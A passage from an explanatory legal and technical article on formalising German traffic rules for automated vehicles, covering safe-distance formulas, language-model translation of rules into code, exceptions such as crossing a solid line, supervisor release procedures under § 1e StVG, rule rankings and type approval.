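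In the same year, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues covered motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drawing on court decisions and lawyers' advice as well as the StVO. They added a step, restating each rule in precise everyday language that a lawyer can check before anyone writes a formula. They tested eight of their nine rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. Of these vehicles, 63 per cent always kept a safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit, and 37 per cent obeyed all eight rules. In 2022 Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff took the same approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

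The motorway team's rule on unnecessary braking changes considerably between the everyday version and the formula. The everyday version mentions an obstacle in front, but the formula covers only vehicles. When no vehicle is ahead, the formula classes any braking harder than 2 m/s² as unnecessary, a limit well below the 5 m/s² emergency threshold in approval law. A car that brakes hard for a wild boar on an empty motorway therefore violates the formula, although § 4(1) allows such braking.

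The printed formula also reads "if the car is slowing down, then…" where it should read "the car is slowing down and…". Taken literally, it classes every car that is not slowing down as braking unnecessarily. About 95 per cent of the vehicles passed this test, so the software evidently did not apply the formula as printed. A lawyer who had to approve the formula would have had little chance of noticing the error.

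### The safe distance in numbers

Under § 4(1) the follower must normally be able to stop even if the leader brakes suddenly. If the follower travels at speed *v*, reacts after time *t* and brakes at *a*, its stopping distance is again *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*). A leader travelling at *u* and braking at *b* stops after *u*²/(2*b*). To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap at least as long as the difference:

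gap = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) − *u*²/(2*b*)

If both cars travel at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) and brake equally well, the last two terms cancel, leaving only the reaction distance. This is about 8 metres for a machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds. The "half the speedometer" rule of thumb gives 50 metres, six times as much. With equal brakes, the formula would give 50 metres only if the reaction time were 1.8 seconds.

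The official table of fines is also based on half the speedometer reading, in metres. Above 80 km/h, fines begin when the gap falls below five tenths of that value, or 25 metres at 100 km/h, and rise with each further tenth. A gap of 8 metres at that speed falls into the second most serious of the five bands. An automated vehicle could therefore keep a mathematically safe distance and still commit an offence that carries a substantial fine for a human driver.

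The next table shows how much the result depends on the three parameters. Both cars are travelling at 100 km/h.

| Follower's reaction time | Follower brakes at | Leader brakes at | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m |
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 18 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 28 m |
| 0.3 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | stops dead | 57 m |

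The second row uses the values of Maierhofer and colleagues. Esterle and colleagues set the reaction time to 1 second. They found more violations than an earlier study by Rizaldi's group, and attributed the difference to including a reaction time at all.

Choosing a value for each parameter means answering a legal question. Setting *t* to 0.3 seconds means choosing the outcome-oriented reading, whereas under the action-oriented reading *t* would be the reaction time of a careful human.

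The developer has to decide how conservative a value to assume for *a*, the vehicle's own braking deceleration. A value of 10 m/s² requires good tyres on a dry road. The vehicle could estimate the grip continuously, but the legal distance would then depend on the quality of that estimate, and a court might ask why the vehicle relied on it in drizzle.

The value of *b* depends on what "brakes suddenly" covers. The vehicle ahead may have better brakes than the automated vehicle, whose software cannot detect the condition of those brakes. If the vehicle ahead drives into a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, and the required gap rises to 57 metres, which the rule of thumb would nearly cover. However, the word "brakes" suggests that drivers need not normally allow for such a collision.

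The formula can also miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only the points where they come to rest. If the leader brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower reacts after 1 second and brakes at 10 m/s², the formula gives minus 11 metres, as if the cars could overlap. But the follower closes in by 5 metres before its stronger braking takes effect. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the leader can always brake harder than the follower.

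Even with the right parameters, an 8-metre gap protects only against hitting the car in front. The driver of that car will probably feel harassed by a vehicle less than two car lengths behind, which could breach the ban on annoying others in § 1(2). A short gap also forces the automated vehicle to copy every hard stop almost at once, which gives the human driver behind it less warning. A cautious developer would therefore treat the formula as one lower limit among several, including the 25 metres from the table of fines, and have the vehicle aim for close to 50 metres where traffic allows.

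Larger gaps have a drawback, because other drivers move into them. Maierhofer and colleagues give the vehicle three seconds to restore a safe distance after someone cuts in. Suppose this happens at 100 km/h and leaves a gap of 8 metres. Getting back to 10 metres within three seconds takes only light braking, at about 0.5 m/s². To get back to 50 metres in that time, the vehicle would have to brake to a standstill on the motorway, which the next sentence of § 4(1) forbids. Braking gently at 1 m/s², it would need about nine seconds. A developer who changes one number in such a formula therefore has to recheck the others.

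### Making the words mean the same thing

The distance formula leaves out the word "normally" in § 4(1). Westhofen and colleagues faced this problem when they worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise the StVO's rules for motorway driving. They wrote two versions of the distance rule. The version for confirming compliance covers all vehicles outside a convoy. The version for confirming a violation covers only those also moving faster than 36 km/h, because cars legitimately bunch up when a queue starts moving.

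The monitor gives no verdict when a car has neither provably complied with the rule nor provably broken it, as when it pulls away from a jam at 20 km/h, two metres behind the car ahead. This is less tidy than a single formula but more honest, because the lawyers had no answer for these cases that the software could implement.

The project identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them, but only 62 per cent of those completely. The rest depended on terms that the team could define only in part or not at all. These made up fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms the team needed, and about half of them were vague legal concepts. Most of the vocabulary of motorway driving can therefore be defined, but a few of the difficult terms, such as "endanger", appear in many rules.

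In the team's view, the congruence problem begins with single words. People connect a word with a concept, and the concept with a set of things in the world. Two readings of a rule are congruent if every word they share refers to exactly the same things in both. For example, a lawyer may count a tram as a vehicle, while an engineer has trained the car's recognition software only on pictures of vehicles with road wheels. Both say "keep a safe distance from vehicles", and neither notices the disagreement until the car gets too close to a tram.

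The lawyer's reading of a rule passes through requirements engineers, designers, programmers and testers before it reaches the software, and its meaning can shift at every handover. To address this, the team agrees on a small set of basic terms for things that sensors can detect, and defines all other terms from these. The team also records who defined each term, so that after an incident such as a near miss with a tram, someone can find the faulty definition.

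Westhofen and colleagues do not expect perfect congruence, and aim only for a legal expert to agree whenever the system classifies its conduct as lawful. The system may then err only by treating lawful conduct as forbidden. This is a sensible aim for the distance rule, where excessive caution means a slightly larger gap. It helps less with hard braking, where a car that doesn't brake hard because it wrongly classifies doing so as unlawful may hit somebody.

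### Language models as translators

Writing more than a hundred formulas by hand is slow, and since about 2023 researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that used GPT-4 and an older model to translate rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, with people still checking the output.

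Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tried to do without that help. They took 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One forbids a vehicle's load from sticking out over the line, and another allows this if traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic would not. They had GPT-4.1 translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Given worked examples and the plain text, it got 12 of the 20 right. It got 15 right when the prompt instead led it through four steps: identify who may do what, describe the scene, write the logic and explain the result.

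In one case the model, working from the plain text, changed an "or" to an "and", so that a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left became a lane for cars doing both. No method correctly translated the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because the translations lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, since Prolog has no built-in way to represent time.

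GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current ones would probably avoid many of these mistakes. But a better model would not solve the other problem the team reports. When a rule contained an open term, GPT-4.1 wrote a label such as "safe distance" into the program without a number. This is faithful to the StVO, which gives no number either. If a model did supply one, it would be making the choice that the developer has to justify.

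*SanDRA* (2025) uses the formulas to supervise a language model. The model proposes driving decisions, and a separate check tests them against formalised traffic rules, including the 2020 version of the safe-distance rule. The system keeps the rules out of the model's instructions because the model might interpret them in different ways. What counts as lawful therefore depends on the formula, and its parameters matter more than before. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with rules ranked by importance, some of which a vehicle may have to break.

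### A pedestrian crossing from question to code

Salem and colleagues criticise direct translation because the resulting formula does not show the assumptions behind it. Anyone who later reads "0.3 seconds" cannot tell whether it came from a court, a test track or a guess. Their alternative, which grew out of the 2022 paper *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, starts by distinguishing norm behaviour (*Normverhalten*) from target behaviour (*Sollverhalten*). Norm behaviour is what law, society and ethics demand in general, and these demands may conflict. Target behaviour is what the vehicle shall do in a particular scene, after the developer has resolved the conflicts.

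The paper's example is § 26 StVO, which requires drivers to let pedestrians cross at a marked crossing when the pedestrians recognisably want to use it. In scene A, a pedestrian walks straight onto the crossing. In scene B, the pedestrian steps into the road a little before the crossing, between it and the approaching vehicle.

Like the audit, the analysis follows the method of a German legal opinion. It opens with the premise (*Obersatz*), which here is the question of which duties § 26 places on the driver in these two scenes. Lawyers usually ask a yes-or-no question, but the team asked an open one to find out which facts matter.

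The administrative regulation defines a crossing as needing the striped road marking (sign 293), and a blue sign (sign 350) also indicates it. The subsumption compares the scene with these definitions. Both signs are present, so there is a crossing. A pedestrian is near it, and the team assumes that anyone near a crossing wants to use it. In both scenes, the driver must therefore approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

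They begin to formalise only at this stage, by building two ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that list kinds of things and the relations between them. One describes the road, with its lanes, signs and pedestrians. The other contains the legally relevant facts, the possible manoeuvres and the legal source of each. A grid of twelve zones around the vehicle connects the two, so that the software can place a sign "in front" or a person "front right".

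A few rules then determine the manoeuvre from the scene. If the vehicle has detected both the marking and the blue sign and is near them, there is a valid crossing. If a pedestrian is near a valid crossing, the pedestrian intends to cross. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the vehicle stops. A program called a reasoner applies these rules and checks whether they contradict one another.

The rules were consistent, and the vehicle stopped in scene A. In scene B it drove on at its desired speed and hit the pedestrian. The written analysis had counted this pedestrian as near the crossing, but the software defined "near" as standing in the zone beside it, and she stood one zone further back. This is an example of the congruence problem arising within a single team's paper. The consistency check could not find the mistake because the rules did not contradict each other.

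The team then removed the pedestrian's exact position from the rule, so that a pedestrian's presence was enough, noting that German courts had in some cases let pedestrians cross outside the markings. The vehicle now stopped in both scenes, but it would also stop for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people waiting for a bus. The next version would have to account for posture. Each version makes the meaning of "recognisably" a little more specific and records an assumption that someone can challenge.

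A sceptical lawyer could find other weaknesses in the published rules in the same way. A crossing counts only if the vehicle has detected both the marking and the blue sign, although the administrative regulation makes only the marking obligatory. If a parked van hides the blue sign, the rules do not require the vehicle to stop. The result also leaves out "moderate speed", since the software can choose only between continuing at the desired speed and stopping. This omission matters because pedestrians rely on cars slowing down early.

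Salem and colleagues found that lawyers could work with a diagram that shows each fact as a dot and each inference as an arrow. By using it, they would presumably find more such gaps.

The method has so far been tested on a much smaller scale than the temporal-logic formulas. The team modelled two scenes and part of one section of the StVO by hand, and did not investigate whether this would be practical for thousands of scenes. Maierhofer and colleagues, by contrast, could run their formulas on 2,500 vehicles and count the violations.

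The two approaches are also closer than the criticism suggests, because the motorway team records the legal source of each rule and a version in everyday language. It does not record which scenes it had in mind. Salem's group itself suggests adding temporal logic for more detailed scenes. For a rule like the safe distance, it would make sense to do the legal analysis first, write down the reasons for *t*, *a* and *b*, and then use the formula.

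### Whether law can be formalised at all

Many lawyers doubt the whole undertaking. Salem and colleagues, including Steege, report that German legal scholars do not generally accept that the law may be formalised. There are several objections, some stronger than others.

One difficulty is that open terms are open for a reason. Maierhofer and colleagues say traffic rules are vague because courts have to judge accidents that nobody measured, so precise rules would have been useless to them. They argue that precise rules now make sense because automated vehicles record everything around them. This is a fair point about distances, but it does not explain "compelling reason", which would still be open to interpretation if the court had a perfect recording of the incident with the fox. A formula for the term would cover only the reasons its author had thought of.

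Another objection concerns subsumption, which in its textbook form is a simple deduction: drivers must stop for people who recognisably want to cross, this person does, so the driver must stop. A computer does that step perfectly. The difficulty lies in deciding whether this person, with one foot on the kerb and a phone in her hand, recognisably wants to cross. A lawyer decides by going back and forth between the facts and the purpose of the rule. In Salem's rules, someone makes that judgement in advance by writing a rule that treats nearness as intention to cross, and the computer then applies it to people its author never saw.

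Case law also changes, and a formula will not reflect the change until someone edits it. This seems the weakest of the objections, since human drivers do not read rulings either, and a developer who has documented the source of each assumption at least knows which one to update.

Salem and colleagues reply that the assumptions in a formalised specification are visible, so people can challenge them when the vehicle does something wrong. They do not claim that such a specification guarantees lawful behaviour.

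They could have made a stronger argument for formalising § 26. An automated vehicle will brake for some pedestrians, at some distance, whether or not anyone has formalised the rule. If no one writes that threshold down, it will still exist in a trained neural network, where neither a judge nor the vehicle's developers can easily read it. A debatable formula is better than that because people can examine it.

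This answers the objection that formalisation takes judgement away from people, but it does not make the developer's judgement a legal one. It also does not help much if the manufacturer keeps the assumptions to itself. It might be better for the state to set some of them, and it could publish parts of the traffic code in machine-readable form.

Formalisation can also show where the code itself needs clarifying. Esterle and colleagues noticed that on motorways the zipper rule contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway, since the StVO does not say that one is an exception to the other. They asked for a future version of the code to clarify this. A lawyer would probably see no contradiction, treating the right of way as the special rule for traffic joining from a slip road and the zipper rule as the one for lanes that end. But this reading depends on ranking the two rules,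 which a machine cannot do until someone specifies which rule takes precedence.

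## Deciding when a vehicle may depart from a rule

A delivery van is unloading in the only lane on its side of the road. A solid line separates that lane from the oncoming one, which is free as far as anyone can see. Drivers may not cross a solid line (sign 295), even partly, but most would check for oncoming traffic and cross it briefly to pass the van. An automated vehicle can detect the line, the van and the free lane, so its developer has to decide whether it may do the same.

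*Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* uses a similar scene, with a blocked lane, to illustrate the difference between norm behaviour and target behaviour. The general norm is that vehicles do not cross solid lines, but a developer could specify that the vehicle crosses the line in this scene and justify this by necessity under § 16 of the Administrative Offences Act (*Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz*, OWiG). Courts and ethics councils would judge afterwards whether the justification was legitimate.

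### Necessity for one driver and for a fleet

Under § 16 OWiG, a person who breaks a rule to avert a present danger to life, health, property or another protected interest does not act unlawfully if three conditions are met. There must be no other way to avert the danger, the interest being saved must substantially outweigh the one that suffers, and the act must be an appropriate means.

Crossing the line to pass the unloading van probably fails the first condition of necessity, because being late is not a danger. A driver who crosses to get away from a burning van has a much better case, although the line and the manoeuvre are the same. A car that has broken down and will stand there for three hours falls somewhere in between, since nobody is in danger but hardly anyone would expect traffic to wait for the tow truck. Necessity therefore doesn't cover the most common version of this situation.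 People cross anyway, and the authorities, who have discretion over minor offences, often take no action, but a developer can't treat this tolerance as permission.

German criminal law also has a weaker form of necessity, which excuses a person under extreme pressure although her act remains unlawful. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel set up by the federal transport ministry, considered a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others. It called the act unlawful but not necessarily culpable, in a passage reproduced in Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive us*. Software is under no such pressure, so this excuse can hardly apply to a vehicle, but a justification could, because it depends on the danger and the interests at stake.

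The commission added that judgements made in retrospect, taking special circumstances into account, "cannot readily be transformed" into programming. This also applies to the solid line. A court decides whether one driver had a good enough reason, given what she faced at that moment, whereas a developer has to write the exception in advance for every vehicle that runs the software.

A company that writes an exception in advance will also find it harder to claim necessity, because it must show that there was no other way. The driver behind the burning van has seconds to decide, but the company has years in which it could route its vehicles round the street or ask the authority to change the marking.

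The number of vehicles running the same software also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 vehicles meets a blocked lane once a week, and that one crossing in 100,000 ends in a head-on collision. The fleet makes 52,000 crossings a year and causes such a collision about every second year. A private driver who crosses just as often and as carefully would cause one in roughly 2,000 years. An authority assessing the software would therefore see a decision to accept a serious crash about every two years to save time, even though a court judging a single crossing would see a sensible driver. Waiting behind the van also carries risks, such as a rear-end collision, which a fair comparison would have to include.

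It is still possible to state an exception in advance. One of the rules that Zin and colleagues translated into code is a court-made exception for loads that stick out over a solid line. Unlike "cross if the lane is blocked", this exception specifies the danger and protects the people on the other side.

### Stopping, proposing and waiting for release

The 2021 bill sets out a procedure for autonomous vehicles that encounter a blocked lane (§ 1e(2) nos. 3 to 5 StVG). The solution is simpler for a Level 3 vehicle, which can hand over to its driver, who then decides whether to cross the line.

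Under no. 3, the vehicle must put itself into the minimal risk condition if it could continue the journey only by violating road traffic law. In this scene it would presumably stop behind the van with its hazard lights on. This duty does not arise if the vehicle can turn off or take a lawful detour. The bill does not specify a waiting time, although the van may leave in two minutes and the vehicle could then continue lawfully. The developer therefore has to decide how long the vehicle should wait before it counts as unable to continue lawfully. Waiting too long burdens other road users, because the stationary vehicle lengthens the obstacle and every human driver who passes both has to spend longer on the wrong side of the road.

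The text of no. 3 refers to road traffic law as a whole (*Straßenverkehrsrecht*), whereas the official reasons mention only the StVO. The text takes precedence, so a manoeuvre that breached the StVG itself would also trigger the stop.

No. 4 then requires the vehicle to propose manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and to send her the data she needs to assess the situation. She decides whether to release a proposed manoeuvre, and if she does, the vehicle carries it out itself. The Bundesregierung gives the example of using the oncoming side of the road to pass a crashed vehicle.

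It makes more sense for the supervisor to approve the crossing and let the vehicle choose the moment than for her release to mean "go now". Suppose the vehicle starts from a standstill, accelerates at 1 m/s² and has to cover 30 metres on the oncoming side. By the formula *t* = √(2*s*/*a*), this takes about 7.7 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels about 108 metres. The oncoming lane therefore has to be clear for nearly 140 metres. A car that is 300 metres away when the supervisor starts looking at the pictures will arrive 22 seconds later, perhaps just as she presses the button.

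Under no. 5, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse it and go into the minimal risk condition. The test is danger, not legality, so the vehicle may have to carry out an order to cross the line but must refuse it if a cyclist is coming. Damage to property is not a ground for refusal under no. 5, though the accident-avoidance system required by no. 2 should keep the vehicle from scraping the van.

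Read literally, no. 5 does not cover manoeuvres the vehicle itself has proposed under no. 4. The drafters perhaps assumed that a vehicle would not propose anything dangerous. But a safe proposal can become dangerous while the supervisor considers it, so a careful developer will have the vehicle check every manoeuvre again before moving, whether or not the vehicle proposed it.

A harder problem is what "would endanger" means for software that works with probabilities. Driving on the oncoming side always carries some risk. A vehicle that refuses whenever it can't rule out a hidden cyclist will never pass the van, and the bill doesn't specify how low the probability of endangering someone must be before the vehicle should go. A vehicle that mistakes a shadow for a cyclist will also refuse, and no. 5 doesn't let the supervisor overrule it. She can deactivate the vehicle, but this too puts it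 into the minimal risk condition, and someone may then have to drive it away manually.

§ 1e(3) adds a procedure for other situations that the vehicle can't resolve alone. It is enough that the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre and that the vehicle requests one in good time and can carry it out. The government had in mind a vehicle that is already standing safely but cannot determine whether a particular manoeuvre is permissible. Its examples are a traffic light stuck on red and a vehicle that has stopped on the hard shoulder and should move on slowly to the next lay-by to let its passengers out. The government also discusses the solid line here, and expects that the technology will at first not resolve every such case by cooperating with other road users as people do.

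The government excluded brief disturbances while the vehicle is moving, which the vehicle has to handle by itself. If a child runs out from behind the van, there is no time to ask anyone. The wording of no. 3 fits this exclusion, since it concerns continuing the journey, not avoiding a collision. The vehicle can therefore presumably swerve over the line without a release to avoid the child, on the basis of the accident-avoidance requirement in no. 2 and the idea behind § 16 OWiG.

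### Whether a release makes the crossing lawful

Gstöttner, Jessen, Lachmayer and Uhlmann asked in the title of their 2021 article whether automated vehicles may break the law. Under German law, a driver with a valid justification has not broken the law. One could conclude that a vehicle whose crossing meets the conditions of necessity is not "violating road traffic law". No. 3 would then not apply, and the vehicle could cross without requesting permission.

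A similar idea comes from the United States. The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes told Stanford HAI that researchers began their work with Ford by asking whether the company's policy of always following the law applies to automated driving. They looked beyond the traffic code to appellate decisions and jury instructions, which are also part of the law. On this view, a vehicle can depart from a provision of the code and still follow the law.

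The government's reasons suggest the opposite for standing obstacles. They describe the supervisor's task as releasing manoeuvres that would violate rules "in the abstract" but are permissible in the specific situation. This implies that the abstract violation triggers the stop and that a human then decides whether an exception applies. Otherwise the vehicle would have to determine whether its own departure from the rule was justified, and no. 4 would have little effect.

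The effect of the release is less clear. It might itself permit the crossing, as a police officer's direction takes precedence over a sign, or it might only recognise a permission that the law already gives. The first reading is difficult because nothing in the bill expressly exempts the vehicle or the supervisor from the StVO, and it would be surprising if an employee of a robotaxi company could suspend traffic rules from a control room. On the second reading, the supervisor would have to refuse the crossing whenever necessity does not apply, including behind the unloading van and probably behind the broken-down car.

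The second view is tidier but leaves the procedure with few uses. A crashed car is often no more dangerous to the traffic behind it than a van, and the government plainly meant vehicles to get past. It even described crossing the solid line as only "supposedly" (*vermeintlich*) breaking the rules and cited § 6 StVO, which requires drivers who pass an obstacle on the left to let oncoming traffic through first. But that section governs how to pass and doesn't lift the ban on crossing the line.

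A middle position seems most plausible. Parliament created a procedure for such manoeuvres, so it presumably accepted that some of them are lawful even without a danger in the sense of § 16 OWiG, as long as the vehicle is really stuck and nobody is at risk. On this reading, the vehicle could pass the crashed car and perhaps the car with the three-hour breakdown, but it could not pass a van just to save two minutes. The wording of nos. 3 to 5 does not make this distinction, so an operator who relies on it is taking a legal risk.

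It is also unclear whether the supervisor may refuse to release a manoeuvre. Under no. 4 she "can decide" on the release, but § 1f(2) no. 1 of the bill obliges her to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displays it and the data allow an assessment. Read alone, that duty could force her to approve a crossing she considers reckless. The reasons describe assessing the manoeuvre and then releasing it, so she may presumably refuse.

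An operator can avoid some of these questions by choosing where its vehicles drive. The government wrote that places where a vehicle can't comply with the rules are unsuitable as operating areas, and it named level crossings without barriers as a possible example. A shopping street with a solid line and deliveries all morning might be another. Excluding that street is legally safe, but it leaves the people who live there without service.

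### Keeping up with traffic

Unlike the blocked lane, speeding is routine. In the motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of vehicles exceeded the limit. If traffic on a main road in town is moving at 60 km/h where the limit is 50, a vehicle that keeps to 50 will annoy the drivers behind it and may provoke some to tailgate or overtake.

The procedure in nos. 3 to 5 does not help here, because the vehicle can always continue at 50. Necessity is unlikely to help either, because although tailgating is dangerous, the vehicle can usually avert the danger by letting the other car pass. The vehicle also does not breach the ban on obstructing traffic by driving too slowly, since a speed limit is surely a good reason not to go faster.

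The gain from speeding is also small. Driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves one minute over five kilometres, but it increases the stopping distance from 16 to 22 metres for a vehicle that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². A whole fleet driving at 60 also makes that speed more normal for everyone else.

Speeding is perhaps the clearest case in which an automated vehicle can't simply copy human drivers. People often drift above the limit without deciding to, but a manufacturer that programmed a vehicle to exceed the limit would do so deliberately, while declaring to the KBA that the vehicle complies with the traffic rules.

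*Ethics of automated vehicles: breaking traffic rules for road safety* is more open to exceptions. It examines speeding and mounting the pavement, and concludes that the current rules do not suit automated vehicles but that separate rules for them would be inappropriate. It proposes "ethical goal functions", which score possible actions against society's values so that the vehicle can choose the best one.

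The two examples differ under German law. If mounting the pavement is the only way to let an ambulance through, two duties conflict and the vehicle has to break one. Mounting the pavement is then probably the lesser evil, though the vehicle must first confirm that the pavement is empty. Speeding to match the traffic involves no such conflict, only a preference for convenience and smooth flow.

British law is more tolerant of imperfection. Nolte and colleagues note that the Automated Vehicles Act treats a vehicle as travelling "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A vehicle that occasionally misses a faded sign can meet this standard. The standard is poorly suited to deliberate speeding, because a vehicle instructed to drive at 60 in a 50 zone is certain to commit the infraction whenever the instruction applies.

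Predictability is also an argument against everyday departures from the rules. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) sorts the reasons that experts gave in interviews for a vehicle's behaviour into thirteen categories. Several experts valued compliance with traffic law because it reflects what the public expects and gives a clear standard in unclear situations. The paper's framework puts safety first and allows limited, justified departures where strict compliance would undermine important values. A departure to get past a broken-down car could meet that condition more easily than one to arrive a minute earlier.

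### Ranking the rules

If a vehicle may sometimes depart from a rule, its software needs a way to decide which rule to break. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed "rulebooks", which score each possible course of the vehicle by how badly it breaks each rule. A rulebook also ranks the rules by importance, though it may leave some unranked relative to each other. Where the ranking is complete, the vehicle chooses the course that breaks the highest rule least and considers the next rule only if courses tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* applies the same principle to rules written in temporal logic.

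A simple rulebook for a vehicle behind the van might have three rules: protect people, stay on the vehicle's side of the solid line and avoid delay. Suppose the lane is just wide enough for the vehicle to pass the van without touching the line.

| Option | People | Solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Safe | Respected | Until the van leaves |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 20 cm from a door that may open | Respected | None |
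| Cross when the oncoming lane is clear | Safe | Crossed | A few seconds |

The vehicle's decision depends only on the order of the three rules. If protecting people comes first, then not crossing the line, then avoiding delay, the vehicle waits. If protecting people still comes first but avoiding delay ranks above the line, it crosses the line. If the line comes first, then delay, then people, it squeezes past without crossing the line and endangers the delivery driver, so a strict preference for the written rule can produce the worst result.

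In the table, waiting and crossing count as equally safe. If the software measured risk more finely, crossing would always score slightly worse, and the rule on people would decide the outcome before the other two were considered. The vehicle would never cross, however long the van stood there. Developers therefore need thresholds, which matter as much as the ranking and are easier to overlook. They need one below which a risk counts as zero, and another for delay, because otherwise a vehicle that ranks delay above the line will cross it to save two seconds.

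A goal function replaces the strict ranking with a sum of penalty points. If each minute of delay adds one point and crossing a solid line adds ten, the vehicle crosses once the expected wait exceeds ten minutes. This is closer to how people behave. But a long enough delay would also outweigh a risk to a person, unless the developer excludes this, and a court would have trouble telling from the total which interest prevailed. A ranking is easier to defend for rules that protect life, while points may be acceptable for choosing between crossing a solid line and accepting a long delay.

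In Germany, neither method allows an autonomous vehicle to bypass the supervisor when a lane is blocked. Under no. 4, the software can use a ranking to choose which manoeuvre to propose, but a person must still release it. In an emergency, the vehicle acts on the ranking directly because nobody has time to intervene.

The extreme case is a dilemma in which the vehicle will harm someone whatever it does. § 1e(2) no. 2 puts human life first and rules out weighing lives by personal characteristics. The government gave age, sex and physical or mental condition as examples of these. It based the provision on the Ethics Commission's recommendations and on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life, and chose an abstract rule because no list of cases could be complete. The bill does not specify whether the vehicle may steer towards one person to spare five. *The German Act on Autonomous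 Driving* finds that the term "personal properties" still needs specifying, but that such dilemmas are not yet urgent. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that the vehicle should brake by default and not take evasive action, which would mean that developers do not have to program a choice of victim in most cases.

### Who may decide which rule gives way

Manufacturers currently make most of these decisions. Mercedes-Benz says that it translates traffic regulations into software requirements with experts in development, law, ethics, product safety and certification. Such a team can probably find a sensible ranking, but the cyclist on the other side of the line has not authorised it to decide. The team's employer also has a commercial interest in pleasing customers, who dislike waiting behind vans.

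A project of the Daimler and Benz Foundation lists legal compliance as one value for automated driving, beside safety, mobility and comfort. The list is useful for studying conflicts between these values, but a developer who treated them as competing goals could sacrifice compliance for comfort. The StVG doesn't permit that, because it makes the ability to comply a condition of operation.

If the decision is left to courts, they can consider the actual case, but only after something has gone wrong. They can also rule on one crossing without approving the ranking behind it. A developer might wait years for a ruling that depends on a detail of that case, such as the width of the van.

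*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) assigns this decision to legislators, who would agree on an ethical goal function and enact it. Vehicles could then use the function to choose a course of action, and after an accident a manufacturer could show how its vehicle had applied it. The paper treats learning correct behaviour from examples as a doubtful alternative, because someone would have to collect enough suitable scenarios and still derive the ethical principles behind them.

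German constitutional law supports giving parliament a large part in this. Under a settled doctrine, parliament must itself decide matters that are essential to the exercise of fundamental rights. A ranking that determines who bears a risk to life is probably such a matter, and parliament made a brief decision of this kind in § 1e(2) no. 2. An act of parliament is hardly necessary to set how long a vehicle must wait behind a van before it may request permission to cross a solid line. The ministry could set that time by ordinance, and every manufacturer would then use the same figure.

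## Showing compliance for approval and answering for violations

A developer has set "walking speed" at 7 km/h and the limit for "hard" braking at 5 m/s², and has recorded the reasons. An authority must accept those choices, or at least not object to them, before the vehicle may carry anyone. For autonomous vehicles, the authority applies the German approval and operation ordinance (AFGBV) or the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, and may soon also apply a UN regulation adopted in June 2026.

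### From the interpretation to the permit

According to the official reasons printed by the Bundesrat (2022), the government meant the AFGBV to apply only until EU law caught up. Under it, the manufacturer applies to the KBA for an operating permit and declares that the vehicle meets the functional requirements in Annex 1 and will still meet them as its parts age. The manufacturer also submits an operating manual, a safety concept, a functional description and a catalogue of test scenarios, among other documents. None of these is a list of legal interpretations. The 7 km/h would probably appear as a value in the functional description, and the fox, if it appeared at all, as a scenario in the catalogue.

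Annex 1, in the current text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, requires the vehicle to drive lawfully and names parts of the StVO. The vehicle must keep the distance that § 4 prescribes. It must also recognise police signals under § 36 and take them into account, and recognise emergency vehicles and respond suitably. The Bundesrat had failed to get police signals and sirens into the statute in 2021, but the ordinance covered both a year later.

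The vehicle must "follow" (*befolgen*) special speed requirements, for instance near schools, but only "take into account" (*berücksichtigen*) a police officer's directions, which is weaker wording than one would expect. Although different verbs in neighbouring lines can indicate different duties, the difference here is probably accidental, because a vehicle that took a stop signal into account and drove on would still fail to meet the requirements of § 1e StVG.

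In a few places the ordinance gives a number that the StVO lacks. For example, when the vehicle predicts what others will do, it must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². This rule concerns collision avoidance, but a developer could cite it when choosing how hard the car ahead might brake in the safe-distance formula. With that value, 8 m/s² for the vehicle's own brakes and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the formula gave a gap of 18 metres at 100 km/h. The test criterion for the distance itself only repeats that it must be "appropriate" at all times. To decide whether 18 metres is enough, an examiner therefore has to interpret § 4(1), just as the developer did.

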